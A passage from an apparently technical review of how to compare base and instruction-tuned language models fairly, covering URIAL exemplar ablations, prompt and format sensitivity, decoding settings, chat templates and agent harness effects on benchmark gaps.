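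Better post-training is the natural explanation for the wider gaps, but the prompt may also have suited the newer models less well. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody used those models when choosing URIAL's exemplars. When they searched for another exemplar and added it to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.61, closing half the gap to its tuned version. They chose that exemplar by its MT-Bench results, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated, but part of the original gap was still due to the prompt.

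The questions also differ. Most questions in Lin and colleagues' test called for general advice, information or writing, and only 8% came from MT-Bench. Half of MT-Bench's categories are coding, mathematics, reasoning and extracting information from a text, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong. Over both turns, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.00 on the humanities and its tuned version 9.80, but in mathematics they scored 3.25 and 6.50. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

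### What scores near the top can hide

The five-point scale left little room for differences. On Lin and colleagues' test, the prompted Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 and GPT-4 averaged 4.80, while on MT-Bench's opening questions they scored 7.61 and 8.96. When two answers both earn a 5, the scores can't show that one is better, and this happened very often for clarity. If GPT-4, as the grader, gave no clarity score below 4, the prompted Llama-2-70B received a 5 on 95% of the questions and the tuned version on 92%.

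Han's win rates show a similar effect. Against text-davinci-003, the prompted Llama-2-13B base model was only about 6 points behind its tuned version. Against ChatGPT, a much stronger opponent, the same base model won or drew 38.0% of comparisons and the same tuned model 58.0%, a gap of 20 points.

High averages can also conceal rare, serious failures. The prompted Mistral-7B's safety score of 4.92 out of 5 over 200 harmful requests means that it lost 16 points in total. Sixteen answers might each have lost one point for vague but harmless information, or four answers might have scored 1, the grade for promoting harm or giving dangerous instructions. The average is the same in both cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a developer.

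A model can also score high for factuality on general questions and still get many hard ones wrong. Hua and colleagues picked out the MT-Bench questions with definite answers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether the responses were correct. Mistral-7B with URIAL got 32.5% of these questions right, though it had scored 4.43 out of 5 for factuality on the general test.

Changing the grader can also change the gap. With GPT-4 as the grader, the prompted Mistral-7B scored 0.19 points above its tuned version. In Hua and colleagues' run with GPT-4o, the lead was 0.47, mostly because the tuned model scored 4.03 instead of 4.44. Small leads on MT-Bench also depend on which reported score for the tuned model is used. Hua and colleagues' best prompt for the same base model averaged 6.74 over both turns, above the 6.59 they measured for the tuned version but below the 6.85 that Zhao and colleagues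 report for it.

### A newer base model, with more than a prompt

Llama-3.1, the newest family in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, dates from 2024. A test on the later Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They changed how the base model chooses its tokens instead of relying on a prompt. A second model, the value model, estimates how good the finished answer will be if it continues with a given token. The software then chooses among the base model's leading candidates with probability proportional to

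*P*(token) × exp(*bV*)

where *P* is the base model's own probability, *V* is the value model's estimate, and *b* sets the strength of the steering. It does this only at positions where the base model is uncertain between several continuations, and leaves the other tokens alone.

Qwen3 base models matched or beat their tuned versions in several settings with as few as 20% of the tokens steered. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that base and tuned models differ at a minority of positions. But it isn't evidence that a prompt would do as well, because the value model supplies much of what preference training would have taught the base model, even though the base model's weights stay fixed. The value model is as large as the base model, and Hu and colleagues trained it on data about helpfulness and safety, with scores from a reward model.

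## Experiments that change one part of the prompt

URIAL combines a system prompt, headings and exemplars, so you can't tell from its total score which of them makes a base model act as an assistant. Several groups have therefore changed one part at a time and kept the rest of the test fixed.

### Rules, headings and exemplars

Zhao and colleagues gave the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 every possible subset of URIAL's three exemplars, with and without the rules in the system prompt. The rules made no clear difference to its MT-Bench scores. Scores on the first-turn questions rose with the number of exemplars.

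Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested all eight combinations of headings, system prompt and exemplars on the Llama-2 base models. GPT-4o graded answers to 200 questions from Lin and colleagues' test, half of them harmful requests. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Parts in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, system prompt, headings | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
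| Exemplars, headings | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Exemplars, system prompt | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Exemplars only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| System prompt, headings | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System prompt only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Headings only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Bare question | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

Exemplars matter by far the most. The smallest model scored higher with any prompt that had exemplars than the largest model did with any prompt without them.

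The table provides less evidence about headings, because in prompts with a system prompt or exemplars, removing the headings took away only the # signs and quotation marks and left the labels "Query:" and "Answer:". Only the last two rows compare labeled questions with unlabeled ones, and there the labels added 0.7 to 0.9 points.

Even so, the # signs made a large difference for the 70B model. With the system prompt and plain labels, it began 161 of its 200 answers by writing "Query:" again. The software cut the text off there, leaving nothing to grade. Adding the signs and quotation marks raised the model's average score from 1.74 to 3.81 but barely changed the scores of the two smaller models.

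Rules also matter more than the MT-Bench result suggests, at least for safety. When Huang and colleagues added the system prompt to a prompt with headings alone, the safety score rose from 1.47 to 3.19 for the 7B model and from 1.74 to 4.43 for the 70B model. Zhao and colleagues were unlikely to see this effect, because their version of URIAL contains no safety rules and MT-Bench doesn't test refusals. The rules improved safety less when the prompt already contained exemplars, including one about a harmful request. They raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.75 to 4.97 and lowered its helpfulness from 4.29 to 4.05.

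### What the exemplars need to contain

Zhao and colleagues also took the exemplars themselves apart. They removed the questions, removed the answers, or paired questions with the wrong answers, and then scored two base models on MT-Bench's opening questions. They did this with URIAL's three exemplars and again with three more added:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral-7B v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
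|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers of other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

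The scores without exemplars are surprisingly high, which is largely an effect of the decoding settings.

With three exemplars, the answers alone did nearly as well as complete question-answer pairs, so the base models evidently benefited mainly from examples of good answers. Adding the questions helped more with six exemplars, raising scores by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Both models did worse with questions alone than with no exemplars, perhaps because they continued the prompt with more questions.

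Pairing questions with the wrong answers did the most damage. When each of the six answers was placed under the next question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to 2.13 on a scale whose minimum is 1, although every correct answer was still in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that random labels do little harm in classification and multiple-choice tasks. A randomly labeled movie review still shows the model which labels exist, but a model that imitates an answer about turkey under a question about energy will give answers that don't address the question, and so fail an open-ended test.

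The exact ranking of the bad prompts is less certain. Answers from other categories hurt Mistral far more than shifted answers did, but the reverse was true for Llama with six exemplars. Each condition used a particular set of pairings, so a different set might change the order.

The style of correct answers matters too, especially for small models. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's questions and replaced its answers with ones written by GPT-4. In otherwise identical prompts, this changed the average score by up to 0.47 points for the 7B model, 0.18 for the 13B model and 0.07 for the 70B model. Using a different version of the headings or the system prompt never changed the average by more than 0.08.

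Most of the loss in the two smaller models was in safety, and Huang and colleagues traced part of it to one missing sentence. Asked how to torture a friend, GPT-4 expressed sympathy and argued against revenge but never explicitly refused, whereas URIAL's answer includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." Adding that sentence to GPT-4's answer raised the safety score from 3.50 to 3.88 for the 7B model and from 3.84 to 4.36 for the 13B model. With URIAL's own answers, the models scored 4.97 and 4.95, so the missing sentence explains about a quarter of the 7B model's safety loss and about half of the 13B model's.

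Lin and colleagues concluded that URIAL is robust to the choice of exemplars, because a second set of three gave Mistral-7B an average of 4.64, compared with 4.63 for the original. This test of one alternative set on one model suggests that the topics of the exemplars matter little, which fits the other results, but it can't rule out a large effect from answers in a different style.

### How many exemplars help

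Lin and colleagues found no overall benefit from giving Mistral-7B eight exemplars instead of three (the scores were 4.62 and 4.63). Zhao and colleagues tested many more exemplars, drawing them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 demanding requests with answers by GPT-4-Turbo, and repeating each draw five times. Scores on MT-Bench's opening questions rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 exemplars, then leveled off. Llama-3.1-8B, whose context window fits more than 200 exemplars, scored slightly lower with more than 100.

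Results follow the same pattern on AlpacaEval 2.0, a larger test with 805 requests. An automatic judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the win rates are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Mistral won 2.9% of comparisons without exemplars, 12.0% with one SkillMix exemplar, 14.9% with ten and 13.8% with fifty. With the same numbers of exemplars, Llama won 3.0%, 8.7%, 15.1% and 15.5%. The first exemplar brings much of the benefit, and going from ten to fifty adds almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the style of an answer from exemplars, but that the signal is too weak for it to learn much else.

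The source of the exemplars also mattered. Three random SkillMix exemplars matched URIAL's on Mistral and beat them on Llama, while three from another instruction set, Evol-Instruct, did worse than URIAL's on both models.

Exemplars that help a base model can hurt its tuned counterpart. The tuned Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 7.92 on the opening questions with nothing added, 7.80 with the rules, and 7.58 with all of URIAL. With URIAL's questions but not its answers, it scored 4.29, because it sometimes tried to answer every question in the prompt. The base model scored 6.99 with URIAL. It trails the tuned model by 0.93 points when only the base model gets URIAL and by 0.59 when both do, so more than a third of the first gap comes from not giving URIAL to the tuned model.

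*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that exemplars changed the gap on math problems much more. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct. On a set of grade-school problems, the base Llama-3-70B led its tuned version by almost 33 points without worked examples, but by only 4 with eight of them (95.4% to 91.5%). The lead isn't a clean measure of post-training, because the base model was made to start each attempt with a different token while the tuned model sampled freely. Still, the large change between prompts is a good reason not to rely on a single prompt.

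### Choosing exemplars by their test scores

Random exemplars may be far from the best ones, so Zhao and colleagues also searched for good ones with a greedy algorithm. They took 100 SkillMix examples, added each in turn to URIAL as a fourth exemplar, and ran MT-Bench with every resulting prompt. They kept the example with the highest score and searched a shorter list for a fifth and then a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers during the search and GPT-4 judged the final prompts. The final scores on MT-Bench's opening questions and the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

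| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| One exemplar added | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

All six searched prompts beat URIAL on MT-Bench, the test the search used. On AlpacaEval, two of Mistral's three did worse than URIAL, and the third gained only 0.33 percentage points. Llama gained about one point. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the search did not completely overfit to MT-Bench. That is a fair reading of the Llama results, but the Mistral results give it little support.

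The search also missed better prompts for AlpacaEval. With three random SkillMix exemplars and none of URIAL's own, Mistral won 12.5% of comparisons and Llama won 11.6%, well above their results with any searched prompt. SkillMix exemplars may have an advantage on AlpacaEval because GPT-4-Turbo wrote both their answers and the answers the models compete against.

The exemplars also did not transfer reliably to other base models. In a separate search, Zhao and colleagues chose three Evol-Instruct exemplars for Mistral, then tried them on two models not used in the search. As they added the exemplars one by one, the MT-Bench score of a Llama-2-7B variant went from 5.19 to 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10, and that of Mixtral-8x22B went from 8.28 to 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58.

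Picking the best of many prompts inflates its score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose 100 prompts have the same true score and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest measured score will then be about 2.5σ too high on average. Three runs of the tuned Mistral on the same input had a standard deviation of 0.08, which would make the top-scoring prompt look about 0.2 points better than it is. Judging the final prompts again with another model removes much of this error, but not the part that comes from the 80 questions, because an exemplar may happen to suit those questions and few others.

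A control chosen this way is biased, because the base model's prompt contains information about the test and the tuned model has had no such help. The gap between them therefore shrinks for a reason unrelated to post-training. The search is still useful for estimating the best a base model can do, provided that researchers choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

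### Order, layout and wording

Changes that leave a prompt's content alone can also have large effects. Much of the early evidence concerns the order of exemplars in classification tasks. According to the literature review in *Order Matters* (2025), Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a good order could bring a model close to the best results of the time on tasks such as sentiment classification, while a bad order could leave it little better than guessing. According to the same literature review, order can matter about as much as the choice of exemplars.

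It is unclear how far this applies to URIAL. Three exemplars can be ordered in only six ways, but six can be ordered in 720. Zhao and colleagues always put added exemplars before URIAL's three, so their results don't separate the effect of an exemplar from that of its position.

Sclar and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurements of the effect of layout, varying formatting details while keeping the task the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats for Llama-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the difference reached 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was only 6.4. The extreme cases are therefore not typical, but even 6.4 points would be enough to hide or create many of the gaps between base and tuned models.

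In newer measurements, the effect of changing the prompt also varies greatly by task. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a Finnish test suite, includes five versions of each prompt. On a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy averaged across all the models ranged from about 37% to 57% depending on the version, but on many other tasks the five versions gave similar results.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that tuned models were less sensitive to the prompt than their base models. A poor choice of prompt would therefore distort mainly the base model's side of the comparison. The paper also found that sensitivity dropped substantially when the prompt went from no examples to one, so a control prompted with examples should be steadier than one given a bare question.

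*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found no such advantage for tuned models when the parts of a multiple-choice item were reordered. Putting the passage before the question and options instead of after them raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in base models and 14.1 points in tuned ones. Adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy in the weaker order by only 3.1 points. Post-training and examples may both make a model less sensitive to wording and layout without helping it when the prompt presents information in an awkward order.

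### The first tokens of the answer

A prompt can also include the beginning of the model's answer, as in the "Okay" experiments on Olmo-3-7B. Wang and colleagues also tested such openings with a prompt that contained four worked math problems. Qwen3-14B-Base solved 52.3% of MATH-500 problems with this prompt alone and 83.0% when its answer began with "Alright,". Olmo-3-7B rose from 38.8% to 67.5% with the opening that worked best for it. The small model SmolLM3-3B gained nothing from an opening after the worked problems, although the same kind of opening had raised its accuracy by 31 points when the prompt had no worked problems.

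The four worked examples may even have lowered Qwen's score. It solved 72.2% with no examples and a plain instruction to reason step by step, about 20 points more than with the four examples. The solutions in the examples are short, and a model that imitates them may stop reasoning too soon. Examples that teach the right format can therefore make a base model look less capable than it is.

Tuned models in their chat templates gained less from a fixed opening. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 92.1% to 93.7%, and the version trained to reason at length went from 96.5% to 96.4%, but neither had much room to improve. The tuned Qwen3-14B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, rose from 87.3% to 93.5%, removing about half of its errors. Choosing an opening for both Qwen models reduced the gap between them from 35.0 points to 10.5.

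Post-training doesn't fully remove this sensitivity. An Olmo-3-32B model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.7% under the prompt used in its training, and adding a fixed opening raised the score by only 0.1 points. Under another reasonable prompt, the model scored 54.3%, and adding an opening raised the score to 92.4%. The training seems to have made a good opening the default for one kind of input, but much less so for others.

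The effective openings are hard to guess. Olmo-3-7B solved 76.6% of the problems when its answer began with a period and a blank line, 26.2% with a period and a single line break, and 41.5% with no fixed opening. Five random pairs of tokens gave between 27.0% and 42.3%, so the gain doesn't come from adding just any opening. In one automated search, another language model proposed openings and received feedback on which answers were correct. The search selected "Let's analyze the problem carefully." for Olmo-3-7B. That sounds more helpful than a blank line, but the model solved only 67.0% of the problems with it.

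Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the text that follows each opening in the training data. To test this, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining, then trained the model on the edited text. The resulting model answered 17% of questions correctly when given the instruction "Think duck duck goose". The model trained on the unedited data answered 6% correctly with that instruction and 12% with "Think step by step". If wording works largely through associations of this kind, the best prompt will differ between base models, and using the same prompt for all of them will favor those whose training data suit it.

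The way an answer opens may also help explain why exemplars work. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the URIAL prompt changes Mistral's probabilities for each token of a given answer. The change was large for the first few tokens and then fell almost to zero. Once an answer has begun well, the base model mostly continues it as it would have without the exemplars.

### Reporting more than one prompt

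A single prompt gives one value from a range that may be wide. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites Sclar and colleagues' recommendation to report how results vary across plausible formats. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) cites Brucks and Toubia, who argue that no prompt is neutral and recommend combining results from several. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies also publish the exact template, decoding settings, item ordering, number of prompt variants, and rule for combining results.

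Researchers should write several prompts for the base model before seeing any test scores, using exemplars from more than one source. They can test all six orders of three exemplars, but need to sample orders at random for larger sets. They should test the tuned model on the same prompts as well as its usual input, so that they can measure both the raw gap and the matched gap. If they also report the best prompt, they should state how many prompts they tried and which questions they used to choose it.

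Results should include the spread across prompts as well as the average. In the invented test of 200 questions about people who don't exist, the prompted base model admitted ignorance on 64% and the tuned model on 72%. Suppose four more prompts give the base model rates of 52%, 58%, 68% and 73%. Its average over the five prompts is 63%, and the results range from a 20-point lead for the tuned model to a 1-point lead for the base model. Asking 2,000 questions instead of 200 would make each of the five rates more precise, but it would not bring them closer together.

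## Chat templates, stopping rules and sampling settings

The software that runs a model also affects its score. It formats the question, picks each token and determines where the answer ends, and changing any of these can matter as much as changing the exemplars.

### Where the answer ends

Suppose a researcher gives a base model a few exemplars and asks how many minutes there are in three hours. The model continues:

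> Three hours is 180 minutes. Question: How many minutes are there in a day? Answer: A day is 1,440 minutes. Question: How many

The first sentence is correct, and everything after it is run-on text. If the software cuts the output at "Question:", the grader receives only the first sentence and marks it right. Without the cut, a program that takes the last number in the output, a common rule in math tests, extracts 1,440 and marks the answer wrong. A model grading for helpfulness would probably take off points for the unrequested quiz after the correct answer. The weights, prompt and generated tokens are the same in all three cases.

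Run-on text does more damage when a model has to use tools. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 base models and their tuned counterparts as agents, which act by writing tool calls, which are commands for software to carry out. A base model that isn't stopped after its call will eventually make up the result too. Oh and colleagues therefore stopped generation at the headings that introduce a tool result or a user message, and at the line that closes a block of tool calls.

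On one test, that last rule would have failed for three base models from the Qwen3.5 family. These models often wrote a short introduction before the call, and the line that opens a block starts with the same characters as the line that closes it, so the software would have cut them off before they wrote any call. Oh and colleagues therefore gave these three a slightly different stop sequence. Llama-2-70B gave 161 blank answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment, also because its output was cut off too early. Counting blank answers would reveal such problems.

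Length limits can differ by accident. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), a model was limited to 700 tokens per answer before fine-tuning and 900 afterward. Equalizing the limits left the accuracy gap between the two versions at 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1 and widened the gap in finding supporting evidence from 0.059 to 0.062. The error was small but affected only the baseline's score.

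### How the software picks tokens

The URIAL study used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench by default varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty. With the URIAL settings, Zhao and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening questions with no prompt and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The tuned version scored 8.06 in their main comparison, so the prompt closed less than a third of the gap that remained after the settings had raised the base model's score.

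Temperature affected the unprompted model the most. With URIAL in the prompt, scores stayed about the same under all settings except a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. The tuned model did about equally well under every setting. Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so better settings alone might have produced part of the 67-point gain Han got from exemplars.

A simple calculation shows why temperature can matter so much to a base model. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every step, one with probability 99% that keeps the answer on course and one with probability 1% that derails it. At a temperature of 1, a 300-token answer stays on course with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sampling at temperature τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ, so at 0.7 the odds of 99 to 1 become about 710 to 1, and the answer stays on course 66% of the time. If post-training has already moved the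 odds to 10,000 to 1, the answer stays on course 97% of the time even at a temperature of 1.

Zhao and colleagues give much the same explanation, that fine-tuning changes the model's probabilities so that even loose sampling produces good text. This is a real effect of post-training that a comparison run only at temperature 0 can't detect.

Always taking the top token can also make a base model get stuck repeating itself. The usual repetition penalty applies to tokens that have already appeared and, if a token's score is positive, divides it by a chosen value. A penalty of 1.15 lowers a score of 10 to 8.7, so at a temperature of 0 the model still picks that token unless another scores above 8.7. In common software the penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, which makes another "Question:" slightly less likely. The penalty can harm program code, where repetition is often correct. Zhao and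 colleagues also ran the test without the penalty and again found that decoding mattered most for the unprompted base model and least for the tuned one.

The best temperature also depends on how the samples are processed. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, had a base model complete statements of fact 64 to 256 times each, cut every output at the first line break, and kept only the answers that recurred. Temperatures between 0.3 and 1.3 worked about equally well once they readjusted how often an answer had to recur. Very low temperatures did worse because they produced nearly identical samples, which add no information.

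### What a chat template does to a base model

Many base models can't use a chat template, so researchers can't always match formats simply by giving both models the tuned model's template. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base plain prompts because it produced gibberish inside the template, and they acknowledge that exemplars in a matched format would have made a cleaner comparison.

*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) explains the cause of a similar failure in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a diffusion model, which fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. In this base model, the embeddings of two chat markers (the lists of numbers that represent them) are all zeros, because training on those markers begins only in post-training. The model therefore gets no signal about where the user's turn ends,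 and it repeatedly writes the role labels as ordinary text.

The same paper added another model's post-training changes to these weights and tested the result on 20 prompts. In the Nemotron template, 12 answers got stuck in loops and the score was 17.9. In the other model's template, whose markers the added training had covered, one answer looped and the score was 60.8. A low score inside a template may therefore mean only that the model never learned the template's markers.

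Some base models handle chat templates well. Oh and colleagues tested eight base models on BFCL, which measures multi-step tool use, using the templates of their tuned counterparts. Six solved no tasks, even with 32 attempts at each. The other two, both from the Qwen3.5 family, wrote valid tool calls and solved 25.9% and 18.9% of tasks on a single attempt, perhaps because their pretraining data contained text in this format. Researchers have to check each base model before treating a template as a fair format for it.

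### Crossing weights with format

With two sets of weights and two formats there are four possible combinations. *As a Language Model* tests three of them on eight pairs of models, with questions about the models themselves, such as what it feels like to be one. Another model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") and whether it claimed an inner life ("I feel"):

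| Weights and format | Disclaimer | Claim of inner life |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The raw gap in disclaimers is 41 points, of which 24 come from the weights and 17 from the template. For claims of an inner life, the tuned weights raised the rate by 9.5 points in plain text and the template then lowered it by 14, so the raw gap suggests that post-training lowered the rate by 4.5 points. There are no results for base models inside the template, so it is unclear whether the template would have affected them in the same way.

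*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested all four combinations on 120 pairs of models from 23 families to find out which model in each pair better predicts what people do in games. The data contain 10,050 decisions by people who bargained over money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played one of two classic two-player games for ten rounds.

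For each decision, the model receives the rules and the history of the game, followed by the start of a data record that breaks off where the decision belongs. Like the fixed openings that helped Olmo-3-7B with math, this puts the base model right at the start of the answer. Shapira and colleagues then read the model's probabilities for the permitted words and rescale them so that they add up to 1. When a person can accept or reject an offer, the prediction is

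*p*(accept) = *P*("accept") / (*P*("accept") + *P*("reject"))

Each model's score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual decisions, and the higher score is better. Because this method generates no text, stopping rules and temperature can't affect the scores.

The rescaling is unreliable when the permitted words have little probability. If "accept" has a probability of 6% and "reject" 2%, the formula gives 75% for "accept", although 92% of the probability lies elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a game if either model gave the permitted words less than 80% of the probability on average, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3.

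With each model in its native format, the base model won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons (91%, or 9.7 wins per loss). It won 83% (5.0 wins per loss) when both models got plain text, and 84% (5.3 wins per loss) when both got the chat template. Base models win clearly even with the chat template, which they were never trained on, and this is strong evidence that the difference lies in the weights. The higher ratio in native formats suggests that format adds to the lead. However, the ratios ignore the size of each win, and different pairs may have passed the filters in each format, so the difference between two ratios doesn't measure the effect of format.

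The filters also help explain how base models could do well inside a template that reduces some of them to gibberish, since a base model that gave the permitted words too little probability would have been excluded. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the unfinished record with a looser ending, the base models' probability for the permitted words fell from about 90% to under 10%, too low for a comparison. Across the ten versions of the prompt that did work, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The result therefore applies to base models that have enough structure in the prompt to answer at all.

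Tuned models did better than base models when there was no history to follow. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, where they lost 82 to 4 from the second round on, they won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions. If the format simply handicapped tuned models, it should have hurt them on these decisions too.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts predictions toward how people ought to play. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in those games also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62.

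Base models can also outperform their tuned versions at factual recall. Khalil and Mourad asked for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5% of the true figure. The base version of Gemma-3-27b got 88% right by completing sentences such as "The area of X is". The tuned version got 59% in its chat format and 58% when completing the same kind of sentence, so format explains almost none of the gap. In matched format, the gap was only 8 points for Gemma-2-27b and 5 for Mistral-Nemo. All these scores are slightly too high, because Khalil and Mourad used the same 100 places to choose each model's best wording and to score it.

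One paper concludes that the tuned Gemma-3 model forgot facts it had learned. In 8 to 12 samples per place, the base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of places, and the tuned model did so for 69%. That many samples can easily miss an answer that has become rare, so the result shows only that the facts are harder to get out of the tuned model, which may still have them.

### One scaffold for both models

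Without examples, a plain-text prompt may not show a base model what the task is, but examples taken from the task teach it some of the content. Spangher and colleagues avoided both problems in a study of how well models judge whether a text meets a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. On 65 of 1,270 criteria, agreement with the consensus of a panel of models stopped rising as models got stronger. Spangher and colleagues wanted to know whether post-training had caused this plateau.

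They put the base and tuned versions of seven models behind the same plain-text scaffold, which contains six worked records. The records apply three mechanical rules that appear nowhere in the test, each shown once with a text that satisfies it and once with a text that doesn't. A model can learn the layout from them and sees both possible answers equally often, but it learns nothing about the criteria. For the tuned models that were already on the panel, Spangher and colleagues also had judgments made in chat format, so they could check what the change of format did to the same weights. (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* instead left its tuned model in the template and matched only the wording.)

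The base models reached a plateau on the same criteria, and post-training improved results only on criteria where the base models' results were already changing. Spangher and colleagues conclude that post-training does not cause the plateau. They preregistered the design but changed one validity check before seeing the main results.

The scoring may still be unfair to base models, because the consensus came entirely from tuned ones. A base model that judges a text correctly loses points whenever the tuned models are wrong. GPT-5.6 was a similar case in the study. It was more accurate than the panel's best model on rules with known answers, but it agreed with the consensus less than the panel's top models did.

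### Agents and their harnesses

An agent needs a harness, which is software that gives the model the task and a list of tools, reads and runs its tool calls, and returns the results. Standard harnesses are designed for tuned models with a chat template. For base models, Oh and colleagues wrote a plain-text harness that lists the tools as Python functions, explains how to write a call, and puts the conversation under headings, but includes no solved tasks.

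They then ran eight pairs of models both ways. The table gives the average share of tasks solved on a single attempt in BFCL, in WebShop (a simulated online store), and in ACEBench (another test of tool use):

| Test | Base, plain harness | Tuned, plain harness | Base, chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 15.6% | 16.3% | 5.6% | 42.8% |
| WebShop | 9.7% | 18.3% | 6.3% | 27.2% |
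| ACEBench | 42.6% | 53.3% | 44.2% | 76.2% |

On BFCL, the tuned models lead the base models by 0.7 points when both use the plain harness and by 37.2 points when both use the chat template (the matched gaps). They lead by 27.2 points when each model uses the setup meant for it (the raw gap). For Gemma-4-31B, which model scores higher depends on the harness. In the plain harness, the base model solved 32.8% of BFCL tasks and the tuned model solved 7.5%. With the chat template, the base model solved 0% and the tuned model solved 78.0%.

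Shapira and colleagues got nearly the same answer from both matched formats, so their result supports conclusions about the weights alone. Here the effect of post-training depends on the format, so no single number can express it. Much of these models' gain on BFCL is skill at using tools through one particular interface. That skill is useful to anyone who uses the interface, but the plain harness doesn't measure it.

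The number of attempts matters as well. If a model solves a task in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With each model in its own setup and 32 attempts instead of one, the tuned models' average lead fell from 27.2 points to 12.8 on BFCL and from 17.5 to 2.6 on WebShop. On ACEBench it went from 33.6 points to a deficit of 0.3.

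Oh and colleagues attribute this to post-training making results more consistent. Over 128 attempts at each WebShop task, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved 87.6% of the tasks sometimes but not always, compared with 30.0% for the tuned version. After tuning, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 0% to 26.0%, and the share never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a task has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but more attempts don't help if it always fails. The extra successes are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

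Some tuned models can also reason at length before answering. Oh and colleagues turned this mode off so that every attempt would use roughly the same amount of compute. When they turned it on for two pairs of models as a check, the tuned models' results improved, but the base models still caught up when given enough attempts.

Base models need more support on software repair tasks. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, they continue a log in which each step contains reasoning, an action and its result. The log begins with the first few steps of a tuned model's attempt at the same task, which are checked to make sure they don't reveal the solution. The evaluation software stops the model after every complete action. It rejects the model's first attempt to submit without having edited anything and adds a hint. It gives another hint the first time the model gets stuck repeating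 an action.

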